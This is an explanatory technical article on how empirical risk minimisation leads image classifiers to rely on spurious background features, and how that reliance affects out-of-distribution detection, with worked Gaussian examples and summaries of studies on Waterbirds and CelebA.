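# Empirical risk minimisation, spurious environment features and out-of-distribution detection

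## What are empirical risk minimisation, environment features and out-of-distribution detection?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a model learned in training. An image classifier needs it because the classifier divides its probability among only the known classes, and so gives one of them the highest probability whatever the picture shows. The most common way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means looking for the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Researchers suspect that ERM produces classifiers that rely on the setting of a picture, and can therefore mistake an unknown object in a familiar setting for a known one.

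A classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds might be trained on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against forest. If it is then given a photograph of a boat on a lake, it should decline to classify it, since a boat is neither kind of bird. But most of the training images that showed water were labelled "waterbird", so a classifier that has learned to treat water as evidence may give that label with high confidence. This example comes from *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021), whose definitions much of the later work has adopted.

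### Training by average loss

A loss function puts a number on how badly a model does on one example. For classifiers the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. What one would like to minimise is the expected loss over everything the model might meet, which statisticians call the risk. Nobody can compute that, so ERM substitutes the average over the n training examples in hand:

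$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, x an input, y its label and ℓ the loss. The formula gives every example the same weight and has no term for how the model reaches its answer. Two models with the same average loss are therefore equally good by this measure, even if one recognises beaks and the other recognises lakes.

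In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to make that difference visible. They combined bird photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds with scenes from Places. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. Using the pixel-accurate outlines supplied with the bird photographs, they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background of either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and gave the remaining 5% of each the opposite background.

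The training set has 4,795 images, and only 56 of them show a waterbird on land. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 1,199 images in the validation set and 5,794 in the test set. In these two sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, because the training proportions would leave too few images of the rare combinations for a reliable measurement. The dataset is rather artificial, since the birds are pasted onto backgrounds such as a bamboo forest, but this lets the experimenter control exactly how well the background predicts the label, which is not possible with photographs from the wild.

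### Two kinds of unknown input

Ming and colleagues describe each image as the product of two sets of hidden ingredients:

$$x = \tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_e)$$

The invariant features, z_inv, are the properties that make the input a member of its class wherever it appears, such as the shape of a bird's beak and claws. The environment features, z_e, belong to the setting, which here is the water or the trees. The function τ is the process that turns both into pixels, and the argument does not require knowing what it is. Separating the features this cleanly is an idealisation, since a bird's posture on the water, for example, depends partly on the bird and partly on the lake. The idealisation holds about as well as it can in Waterbirds, where the bird and the background come from different photographs.

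Terms vary between papers. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) call the same two kinds of features "core" and "spurious" in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and other authors call the environment a nuisance.

A group is the set of all examples that share a label y and an environment e. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The correlation strength r is the share of a class that appears in its usual environment:

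$$r = P(e = u(y) \mid y)$$

Here u(y) is the usual environment of class y, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds, and r is the same for both classes. At r = 0.5, the background carries no information about the label. The original Waterbirds has r = 0.95, and Ming and colleagues made versions at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to compare them. In the r = 0.9 version that Zohrabi and colleagues used, 480 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against the other class's usual background. A classifier that used only the background would therefore get about 90% of the training images right. A correlation like this, which holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere, is called a spurious correlation.

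The same notation separates two types of OOD input. Both contain something from outside the known classes, which Ming and colleagues write as z with the subscript Ȳ, where Ȳ is a label outside those classes.

- A spurious OOD input, τ(z_Ȳ, z_e), combines the unknown class with an environment from the training data. The boat on the lake is one.
- A non-spurious OOD input, τ(z_Ȳ, z_ē), combines the unknown class with an unfamiliar environment as well. Their example is a cat indoors.

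The word "spurious" in "spurious OOD" refers to the feature that the boat picture shares with the training images. The name is slightly unfortunate, because the boat really is out of distribution. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath prefer the term "shared-nuisance" inputs. They point out that such inputs matter in practice because known and unknown objects tend to appear in the same settings once a system is in use. For example, a camera fixed above a lake photographs ducks and boats against the same water.

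For spurious OOD inputs on Waterbirds, Ming and colleagues used land and water scenes without birds from Places, rather than pictures of boats. This is in one respect a cleaner test, because a boat might share some curve or colour with a bird, whereas if a classifier labels an empty lake as a waterbird, little besides the lake could explain the error. It is also a narrower test, because it doesn't show what a classifier does when a prominent unknown object could influence its output as well as the background. Their non-spurious images come from three standard collections, one of house numbers (SVHN) and two of assorted scenes (LSUN and iSUN).

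The environment feature can also be something other than a background. In a second task, which uses the CelebA collection of celebrity faces, the classifier separates grey hair from hair of other colours, and the environment feature is gender. In the training set, 82.9% of the grey-haired people are men. The spurious OOD inputs are bald men, who have the environment feature but no hair to classify.

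### Scores and thresholds

A detector computes a score S(x) for each input, higher for inputs that look more familiar, and compares it with a threshold λ. If S(x) ≥ λ, the system accepts the input as in-distribution (ID) and the classifier labels it. Otherwise, the system rejects the input or passes it to a person. Designers usually set λ using only ID data, so that the system accepts a high fraction of ID inputs, commonly 95%. This is convenient because the designer of a bird classifier cannot realistically collect examples of everything that is not a bird. However, a threshold set this way does not guarantee any limit on how many unknown inputs the system accepts.

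Three scores come up constantly. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest, the maximum softmax probability. A network with K classes produces K raw numbers, the logits f_1(x) to f_K(x), and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The score is the largest of these:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

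A network should be less confident on inputs unlike its training data. It often is, but the raw probability can be badly misleading. One classifier of handwritten digits had an average top probability of 91% when given random noise.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, trace part of the trouble to the softmax itself, which keeps only the differences between logits and throws away their overall size. Suppose one image produces the logits 10 and 2, and another produces 4 and −4. The gap is 8 in both cases, so both get a top probability of 0.9997, even though the first image excited the network a good deal more. The energy score keeps the size:

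$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}, \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x)$$

T is a constant called the temperature; with T = 1, the two images score about 10 and 4. Familiar inputs have low energy, so the minus sign gives them high scores, as is the convention. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a classifier of everyday objects and animals. A known image and a photograph of a house number had nearly identical top probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

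Both of these are output-based scores: they use only what comes out of the final layer. A feature-based score looks one step earlier, at the vector h(x) that the network computes just before its logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far that vector lies from the nearest class of training examples:

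$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here μ_c is the average vector of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The expression inside the maximum is the negative of a squared Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance corrected for the spread of the data, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where the training examples vary a lot. The argument for this score is that a classifier's output depends on which side of a decision boundary an input falls and how far from the boundary it lies, so an input can be far from all the training data and still get a confident label, but its distance to the class averages would be large.

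FPR95, one of the two numbers researchers mostly report to compare detectors, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of waterbirds and landbirds and 200 photographs of other things. The experimenter lowers the threshold until 950 of the bird photographs pass, then counts how many of the other 200 pass too. If 148 do, FPR95 is 148/200, or 74%, and the detector has rejected only 52 of the OOD photographs, along with 50 of the bird photographs. Ming and colleagues measured an FPR95 of about 74% for spurious OOD inputs on Waterbirds at r = 0.7 and r = 0.9. In this literature "positive" means in-distribution, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts, rather than a false alarm.

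AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. It depends only on the ranking of the scores. The digit classifier whose confidence on noise was 91% still reached an AUROC of 90% against that noise, because real digits mostly scored even higher.

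FPR95 and AUROC can rank the same two methods differently. With house numbers as the unknown inputs, Liu and colleagues found that replacing the softmax score with the energy score clearly improved FPR95, from 48.5% to 35.6%, but slightly worsened AUROC, from 91.9% to 91.0%. This can happen because FPR95 describes a single operating point, while AUROC averages over all of them. Anyone claiming that one method "detects better" should therefore report both measures, or at least name the one the claim is based on.

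### Detection and generalisation

The phrase "out-of-distribution" also appears in the name of a different problem, OOD generalisation, where the aim is to classify known classes correctly in new settings. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separate the two by what changes. Under semantic shift new classes appear, and the model should not name them. Under covariate shift the classes stay the same while the look of the inputs changes, and the model should normally carry on. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as independent axes, with a bicycle that the system has no category for as an instance of semantic shift and familiar objects at night as an instance of covariate shift. For the bird classifier the cases look like this:

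| Picture | Class | Setting | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on a lake | Known | Usual for the class | Classify |
| Waterbird in a forest | Known | In the training data, but rare for the class | Classify |
| Waterbird in a car park | Known | New | Classify |
| Boat on a lake | Unknown | In the training data | Reject (spurious OOD) |
| Cat in a living room | Unknown | New | Reject (non-spurious OOD) |

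A detector that relied only on the setting would handle the cat correctly and do well on any benchmark made of such cases, but it would wrongly accept the boat and reject the waterbird in the car park. Existing detectors seem to behave somewhat like this. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) concludes that they have mostly relied on covariate shift, and that their performance drops significantly once the test includes known classes in changed conditions. However, Yang and colleagues allow that in some high-risk work, such as classifying medical images, one may want a model to reject any input that differs from its training data, even if it belongs to a known class.

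The two problems are easy to confuse because researchers judge the same training objectives on both. Sagawa and colleagues studied classification and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. On Waterbirds, their standard ERM model had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% and an average accuracy of 97.3% (with the groups weighted as in the training set). They proposed an objective that minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the overall average. Ming and colleagues later tested whether that objective, along with several others designed for generalisation, helped a model reject unknown inputs. An objective that raises accuracy on waterbirds in forests might not help the model reject an image of a boat.

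The case against ERM therefore rests on two separate claims: that ERM encourages a classifier to rely on environment features when those features predict the label, and that this reliance impairs OOD detection. Low worst-group accuracy is evidence for the first claim but little evidence for the second. A high FPR95 on boats or empty lakes would not by itself show that reliance on the background was the cause, because the detector might have failed anyway. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors often would fail even without a misleading background. A model that has learned only to tell cars from trucks may confidently call a dog a truck, because nothing in its training required it to learn what distinguishes dogs from either. To show that the environment is the cause, an experiment has to compare classifiers that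 differ in the correlation they were exposed to or in their training objective, and in as little else as possible.

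## Why does minimising average loss favour environment features?

Both the objective and the optimiser can lead a classifier trained by ERM to use the background of a picture. The objective favours the background when it predicts the label, because the predictor with the lowest average loss then uses it. The optimiser, which lowers the loss by adjusting the parameters in many small steps, can end at a predictor that uses the background even though the bird alone would have been enough. The objective explains less of what happens on Waterbirds than one might expect.

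### The objective

Ming and colleagues work out the best predictor for a simple model with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Both kinds of feature follow normal distributions whose centres depend on the class. With a single number for each feature, the model is:

$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{\text{inv}},\, \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2)$$

The environment mean μ_e measures how informative the setting is about the label. If μ_e is zero, the setting looks the same for both classes.

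The best predictor follows from Bayes' rule. For a feature z with mean yμ and variance σ², the logarithm of the ratio between the two class densities is

$$-\frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{(z+\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}\, z$$

The squared terms cancel, which is why the best classifier is linear. Given the class, the two features are independent, so their contributions add up:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1 \mid z_{\text{inv}}, z_e)}{P(y=-1 \mid z_{\text{inv}}, z_e)} = \frac{2\mu_{\text{inv}}}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2}\, z_{\text{inv}} + \frac{2\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}\, z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

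Here η is the share of examples with y = 1. Ming and colleagues prove the general version, in which the features are vectors that the network may have mixed together. The weights are then 2Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the mean of the mixed features and Σ is their covariance. The expected logarithmic loss is lowest when the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones, so with enough data ERM should approach these weights. The weight on the environment is zero only if μ_e is zero.

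Suppose the invariant mean is 3, both variances are 1 and the classes are equally common. The error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −√(9 + μ_e²). If the environment reverses after training, so that waterbirds appear on land and landbirds on water, the threshold becomes −(9 − μ_e²)/√(9 + μ_e²).

| Environment mean | Weight on invariant feature | Weight on environment feature | Error in training conditions | Error with environment reversed |
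|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.135% | 0.135% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.016% | about 8% |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | under 0.0001% | about 92% |

The weight on the invariant feature stays at 6 throughout, so the classifier keeps using the bird when the background becomes informative and adds the background's evidence to it. This is sensible if conditions never change. At an environment mean of 4, the background is the better evidence. A classifier that used only the background would have an error of 0.003%, compared with 0.135% for one that used only the bird. Ming and colleagues give the general condition, taken from earlier work on invariant learning. With equally common classes and one feature of each kind, the environment feature alone achieves lower risk than the invariant feature alone whenever μ_e/σ_e exceeds μ_inv/σ_inv.

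Waterbirds has two kinds of background instead of a continuous scale, so the correlation strength r replaces the mean in determining the environment's term in the log-odds. This term is +log(r/(1 − r)) on water and −log(r/(1 − r)) on land. Its size is 0 at r = 0.5, about 2.2 at r = 0.9 and about 2.9 at r = 0.95. For a typical waterbird in the example above, the invariant feature of 3 contributes 18, so the background can change the answer only for birds that are hard to tell apart. At r = 0.95, the best classifier would mislabel about 0.6% of waterbirds on land, but using the background would reduce its average error from 0.135% to about 0.05%.

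The standard ERM model that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained on Waterbirds got 40% of its worst group wrong. The comparison is loose, since real beaks may be much harder to read than a feature with mean 3. But in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue without relying on numbers that the objective cannot be the whole reason models use the background. In Waterbirds the bird's body determines the label, so a predictor that reads the bird correctly gains nothing from the background. The ideal predictor therefore ignores the background, in training and everywhere else, yet gradient descent on the average loss still produces models that use it.

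### Earlier accounts of the optimiser

Papers on this subject often use the term "shortcut" for an environment feature that a model can exploit. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, argued that networks learn whichever predictive feature is simplest. They measured a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. In one of their datasets, every input had 50 coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One coordinate needed a boundary with a single piece, and the other 49 needed four pieces each. After training, they shuffled coordinates among the examples to see which ones the network relied on. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 made essentially no difference.

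They found the same with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, where the networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. On the synthetic data, the networks used the simple feature even when it was the less reliable one. Such a network also stays confident when the features it ignores contradict the one it uses, which makes its confidence a poor way to detect unknown inputs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined the idea rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

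Simplicity bias suggests which feature a network will use, and water is plausibly simpler to recognise than a beak. But simplicity bias doesn't explain how the same network fits the training images with misleading backgrounds. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, proposed that it memorises them. An overparameterised model, one with more than enough parameters to fit every training example, can reach zero training error in many ways. If it favours solutions that need little memorising, it may use the background and memorise the roughly 240 exceptions in Waterbirds, rather than use the bird and memorise every bird that is hard to recognise.

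"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" varied the size of a simple classifier built on features from a pre-trained network, using the Waterbirds dataset. The best worst-group error, 26.6%, came from a small model that could not fit all its training data, while models with zero training error did no better than 42.4%. However, all these models were trained with a loss that gave the rare groups extra weight. With plain ERM, worst-group error was high at every size, so overparameterisation cannot explain why plain ERM fails. The paper's contribution is the idea that a model can rely on the environment feature and memorise the training examples that are exceptions to it.

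Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why linear classifiers fail on tasks where the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly and is no more complex than the environment feature. In the simplest case, where the bird and the background are each encoded as ±1, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background, however strongly it correlates with the label. They identified two properties of more realistic data, which they call skews, that lead classifiers to use the background.

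The geometric skew arises because classifying more examples takes larger weights. A classifier can let the background handle the majority, and then needs the invariant features only for the few exceptions, so its weights can be smaller overall. Gradient descent tends towards the separating classifier with the smallest weights. Let q be the size of the invariant weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the data. With a background of ±1, the weight w_e on the background satisfies

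$$1 - 2\sqrt{q} \;\le\; w_e \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} - 1$$

If q is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Swapping the background then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify the examples closest to the boundary, whose margin is 1.

The statistical skew concerns how slowly training removes weight from the background. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the first steps increase the background weight in proportion to 2r − 1, the excess of ordinary examples over exceptions. Later steps remove this weight, but its size relative to the invariant weight shrinks only as 1/ln t after t steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million halves this ratio. To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues took a dataset with equal groups and repeated the majority images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating images adds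 no new ones and leaves the geometry unchanged, but the networks relied more on the environment.

Puli and colleagues later gave perhaps the starkest example. Each input has one coordinate equal to the label, one environment coordinate that is ten times larger and agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 298 coordinates of noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples could reach zero error using the label coordinate alone. The trained model reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but its accuracy was below 40% when the correlation was reversed, even after 50,000 passes through the data. The environment coordinate needs only a small weight because it is large, and the model uses the noise coordinates to fit the exceptions. The model has fewer parameters than training examples, so this failure doesn't require overparameterisation.

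One test of this diagnosis changed the loss to discourage very large margins. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the version of the loss. These losses are still averages over the training examples, so I think the usual explanation gives averaging too large a role. Much of the problem comes from the logarithmic loss rewarding larger margins on examples the model already classifies correctly.

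### A network that learns the environment first

All of these accounts simplify the learning process, most of them by studying linear models. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow a two-layer neural network through ordinary training from start to finish. Every input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on the first two:

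$$y = -x_1 x_2$$

The label y is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, which is the "exclusive or" (XOR) function. A network can't predict the label better than chance from either value alone, so it has to combine them. The third value is the environment feature. It equals the label with probability r, and the network can read it directly. The remaining d − 3 values are coin flips.

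Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight. The network averages its neurons' outputs. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a batch of new examples for each step. For each neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar track the environment weight, which is the weight on the third value, and the invariant weight, which measures how far the neuron has turned towards the XOR pattern. Training has three phases, whose lengths depend on d and the learning rate η.

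1. **Alignment.** This takes only about √(log d / d)/η steps. A neuron with a positive output weight votes for y = +1, and the third value is usually +1 in that class, so the loss falls if the neuron responds to it. The environment weight of each neuron therefore takes the sign of its output weight, crossing zero if it began with the wrong one.
2. **Rapid growth.** Over the next (log log d)/η steps or so, the environment weight grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to r − 0.5. The invariant weight also grows geometrically, but the constant push that gets it started is smaller by a factor of about √d. The reason is that it receives a gradient only from inputs where the XOR pattern decides whether the neuron is active, and amid so many coin flips these are rare at first. By the end of this phase the network's answer on a typical input is simply the third value.
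3. **Suppression.** This phase takes up most of the training. The environment weight w_e now follows

$$w_e^{(t+1)} - w_e^{(t)} \approx \eta\, w_e^{(t)} \left( r - \psi(\bar\gamma^{(t)}) \right)$$

Here ψ(γ̄) is roughly the probability that the network assigns to the label predicted by the environment. The environment weight grows more slowly as this probability approaches r, the correct confidence for a predictor that uses only the environment. The growth of the invariant weight shrinks exponentially as γ̄ rises, because the network already classifies most examples confidently, so they contribute almost no gradient, and because the large environment weight determines whether a neuron is active regardless of the XOR pattern.

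The main theorem gives the outcome. With probability at least 1 − d^(−C), for some large constant C, the trained network satisfies

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{majority}} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{minority}} \le d^{-C}$$

The environment agrees with the label in the majority examples and disagrees in the minority examples. As d grows, the network classifies nearly all of the majority correctly and nearly all of the minority incorrectly. This happens with about as much data as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR when there is no environment feature, so the environment feature, rather than a lack of data, prevents the network from learning XOR.

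The theorem requires an extreme correlation, with a share of exceptions, λ = 1 − r, much smaller than 1/log d. This share must therefore approach zero as the inputs get larger. Only the suppression phase needs this condition. The environment feature's early lead holds at any fixed correlation. Because the condition describes a limit, we can't use it to tell whether the 5% of exceptions in Waterbirds is small enough. The proof also covers only two-layer networks with inputs of ±1 and one feature of each kind.

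### When the correlation is not extreme

If λ stays constant, however, the equation for the environment weight suggests that the network's confidence eventually exceeds r. The bracket would then turn negative and the environment weight would start to shrink, weakening the suppression. In simulations with 100 coordinates and a sufficiently large λ, several neurons began to pick up the XOR pattern around step 500, and the network later classified both the majority and the minority correctly. It kept the environment feature, with some neurons specialising in XOR and others in the environment. This specialisation matters for whether a detector can find the invariant features inside a trained network.

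LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary. They support it with a calculation for one idealised neuron, in which the invariant weight starts at w₀ and overtakes the environment weight at time

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

One unit of time is 1/η steps. If w₀ is 0.001, the invariant feature takes about 18 units to overtake the environment feature at r = 0.9, 84 at r = 0.99 and 570 at r = 0.999. A strong correlation may therefore delay the invariant feature rather than exclude it, but the effect is the same if training stops before the invariant feature overtakes.

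The hopeful version may also not apply to Waterbirds, because a network can memorise the exceptions. The simulated network is trained on new exceptions at every step, so it cannot memorise them, but a network trained on Waterbirds is repeatedly shown the same 56 waterbirds on land. Once it has memorised them, as Sagawa and colleagues suggest large models do, their loss is close to zero and they no longer train the network to rely on the bird.

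The amount of data should therefore matter, and Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) suggest how in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as compression, where the learner minimises the bits needed to describe its rule plus the bits needed to correct the rule's predictions of the labels. At r = 0.95, a rule based on the background leaves about 0.29 bits per label to encode, or some 1,370 bits over the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds. A more complex rule about birds is worth learning only if it takes fewer than that many extra bits to describe. With ten times the data, this limit is ten times higher. On a partly synthetic benchmark, they found that networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order this theory predicts. However, more data can also make a complex but unreliable environment feature worth learning.

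Batch size also affects how much a network relies on environment features. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits and saw them learn the colour quickly and the digit only later. Smaller batches, which make each step noisier, reduced the reliance on colour. In their theory, too, descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut, while descent on small batches favours the invariant feature. The theory assumes from the outset that the network contains a separate part for each feature, which is roughly what LaBonte and Muthukumar saw emerge in their simulations. LaBonte and Muthukumar's main theorem requires very large batches, so it may overstate the problem for networks trained on small ones.

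### Balanced data

At r = 0.5, using the environment does not reduce the average loss. The background's term in the log-odds is log(0.5/0.5), which is zero. The early push that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, 2r − 1, and the growth rate in the XOR network, r − 0.5, are also zero. In the simulations of Sagawa and colleagues, larger models went from doing worse on the worst group to doing better than all the smaller ones once the groups were equal in size.

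*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that a preference for simple functions can make a network perform worse on some groups, even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for the model than others. Balancing the groups also places no direct constraint on how the classifier responds to a lake without a bird, because the loss is averaged only over the training images, all of which contain a bird.

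## How does reliance on the environment make an unknown input look familiar?

A detector that relies on the background can accept an unknown object for two reasons. A familiar background can raise the object's score, or known birds on unusual backgrounds can score so low that the designer has to lower the threshold to keep accepting 95% of known inputs. The lowered threshold may matter as much as the raised score, which is the usual explanation. It could also cause the detector to accept unknown objects on unfamiliar backgrounds.

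### The unknown object scores higher

Zhang and Ranganath note that detectors do worse on the boat on the lake, which has a familiar setting, than on the cat in the living room. They suggest that the classifier's output may depend almost entirely on the setting, so that a lake produces much the same output with or without a bird. In practice the comparison is rather loose, because the test images used for unfamiliar settings, such as house numbers, differ from bird photographs in much more than the background.

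Ming and colleagues showed their Waterbirds classifiers scenes without birds. The classifiers labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. In the hair-colour task, the classifiers labelled 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired. The label therefore follows the environment, but whether the detector accepts a picture depends on how the picture's score compares with the scores of real birds.

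The Gaussian example from the previous section, with an invariant mean of 3, variances of 1 and equally common classes, shows how far apart the two can be. The log-odds are L = 6z_inv + 2μ_e z_e, and the score here is their absolute value |L|. With two classes the highest probability is 1/(1 + e^(−|L|)), so this score ranks inputs exactly as the maximum softmax probability does. For a known waterbird,

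$$L \sim \mathcal{N}(18 + 2\mu_e^2,\; \sigma^2), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{36 + 4\mu_e^2}$$

Landbirds give the mirror image, so their scores have the same distribution. The threshold that accepts 95% of known birds therefore lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean:

$$\lambda \approx 18 + 2\mu_e^2 - 1.645\,\sigma$$

Now take an unknown object whose invariant feature follows N(0, 1), so that on average it leans towards neither class, and put it in the waterbirds' usual environment. Its log-odds have the same spread as a waterbird's and a mean of 2μ_e². It can pass by looking like either class:

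$$\text{FPR95} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2\mu_e^2 - \lambda}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{-2\mu_e^2 - \lambda}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a.

| Environment mean | Mean log-odds, known waterbird | Mean log-odds, unknown object on water | Threshold | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0 | 8.1 | 18% | 97% |
| 2 | 26 | 8 | 14.1 | 20% | 96% |
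| 4 | 50 | 32 | 33.6 | 44% | 90% |

Moderate reliance on the background does little harm to detection because the background raises the scores of known birds too. The gap between the two means is 18 in every row, but the spread grows from 6 to 7.2 to 10, which increases the overlap. At an environment mean of 2, this is slightly offset because an unknown object on water can hardly ever pass as a landbird. Such errors made up half of the false acceptances when the classifier ignored the background. If the environment mean kept growing, FPR95 would approach 95%, and the detector could no longer separate known from unknown objects. Zhang and Ranganath describe this limiting case.

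At an environment mean of 2, the classifier would label 87% of the unknown objects on water as waterbirds, but the detector would accept only 20% of them. Matching the 93.9% that Ming and colleagues observed would require an environment mean of about 2.4, which would give an FPR95 of about 25%, far below the roughly 74% they measured. The example is too simple for the exact figures to mean much, but a classifier can evidently label objects by their background and still support fairly good detection.

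The result also depends on the unknown object's own features. Ming and colleagues assume that these are perpendicular to the direction that separates waterbirds from landbirds, so they carry no evidence for either class. In the example, this means an invariant feature of 0, and FPR95 becomes 0%, 6% and 42% for the three environment means. A classifier that ignored the background would give every such input a probability of 0.5, and the detector would reject them all. When the classifier uses the background and the environment mean is 2, a typical input gets log-odds of 8, which is a probability of 0.9997, but the detector still rejects it because the threshold is 14.1. Their theorem on invariant classifiers proves that some unknown inputs receive very high confidence, but this isn't enough to show that a detector would accept them.

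The assumption that the invariant feature averages 0 fits an empty lake better than a boat, and it excludes unknown objects that resemble a known class. If the average were 1, a third of a typical waterbird's value, FPR95 would be 37% even with no reliance on the environment.

In the Gaussian example, the background's evidence can also grow without limit, whereas in Waterbirds it is capped at about 2.2 for r = 0.9. If the birds were as easy to tell apart as the classes in the example, and a tenth of the known test images had the unusual background, the best predictor would accept about 13% of unknown objects on water, slightly fewer than one that ignored the background. A classifier that used the background only as far as the training data justified would therefore do no worse at detection, so the harm would have to come from classifiers that rely on it more than that.

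Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, comes closer to a direct test of the raised score. Regmi altered training images to disrupt the bird while leaving most of the background intact, and trained a Waterbirds classifier to be uncertain about the altered images. The confidence scores of known and unknown inputs then overlapped less than after standard training, as one would expect if familiar backgrounds had been raising the scores. However, the method also standardises the network's internal features to curb overconfidence, so the altered images may not account for all of the improvement.

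### The threshold falls

A classifier that relies on the background will also be unsure about a waterbird in a forest. Zohrabi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset in which the correlation between environment and class has biased the decision boundary. The classifier is highly confident about an unknown input that shares its environment feature with a known class, but less confident about a known input from a minority group, which lacks the usual environment feature.

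The Gaussian example shows the same pattern. A typical waterbird on land has log-odds of 18 − 2μ_e², because the land background lowers its score, and an empty lake has log-odds of 2μ_e². When the environment mean μ_e is 2, the bird still scores slightly higher than the lake, 10 against 8. When μ_e is 3, the bird scores 0 and the lake scores 18.

These conflicting images, which show known objects in the other class's usual environment, affect every decision the detector makes, because the designer sets the threshold using known inputs. Suppose a tenth of the ID images conflict with the correlation and score lower than all the rest. If the detector accepts 95% of ID images, the 5% it rejects are the lower-scoring half of the conflicting images. The threshold therefore drops to the median score of the conflicting images, and the detector accepts any unknown input that scores above it.

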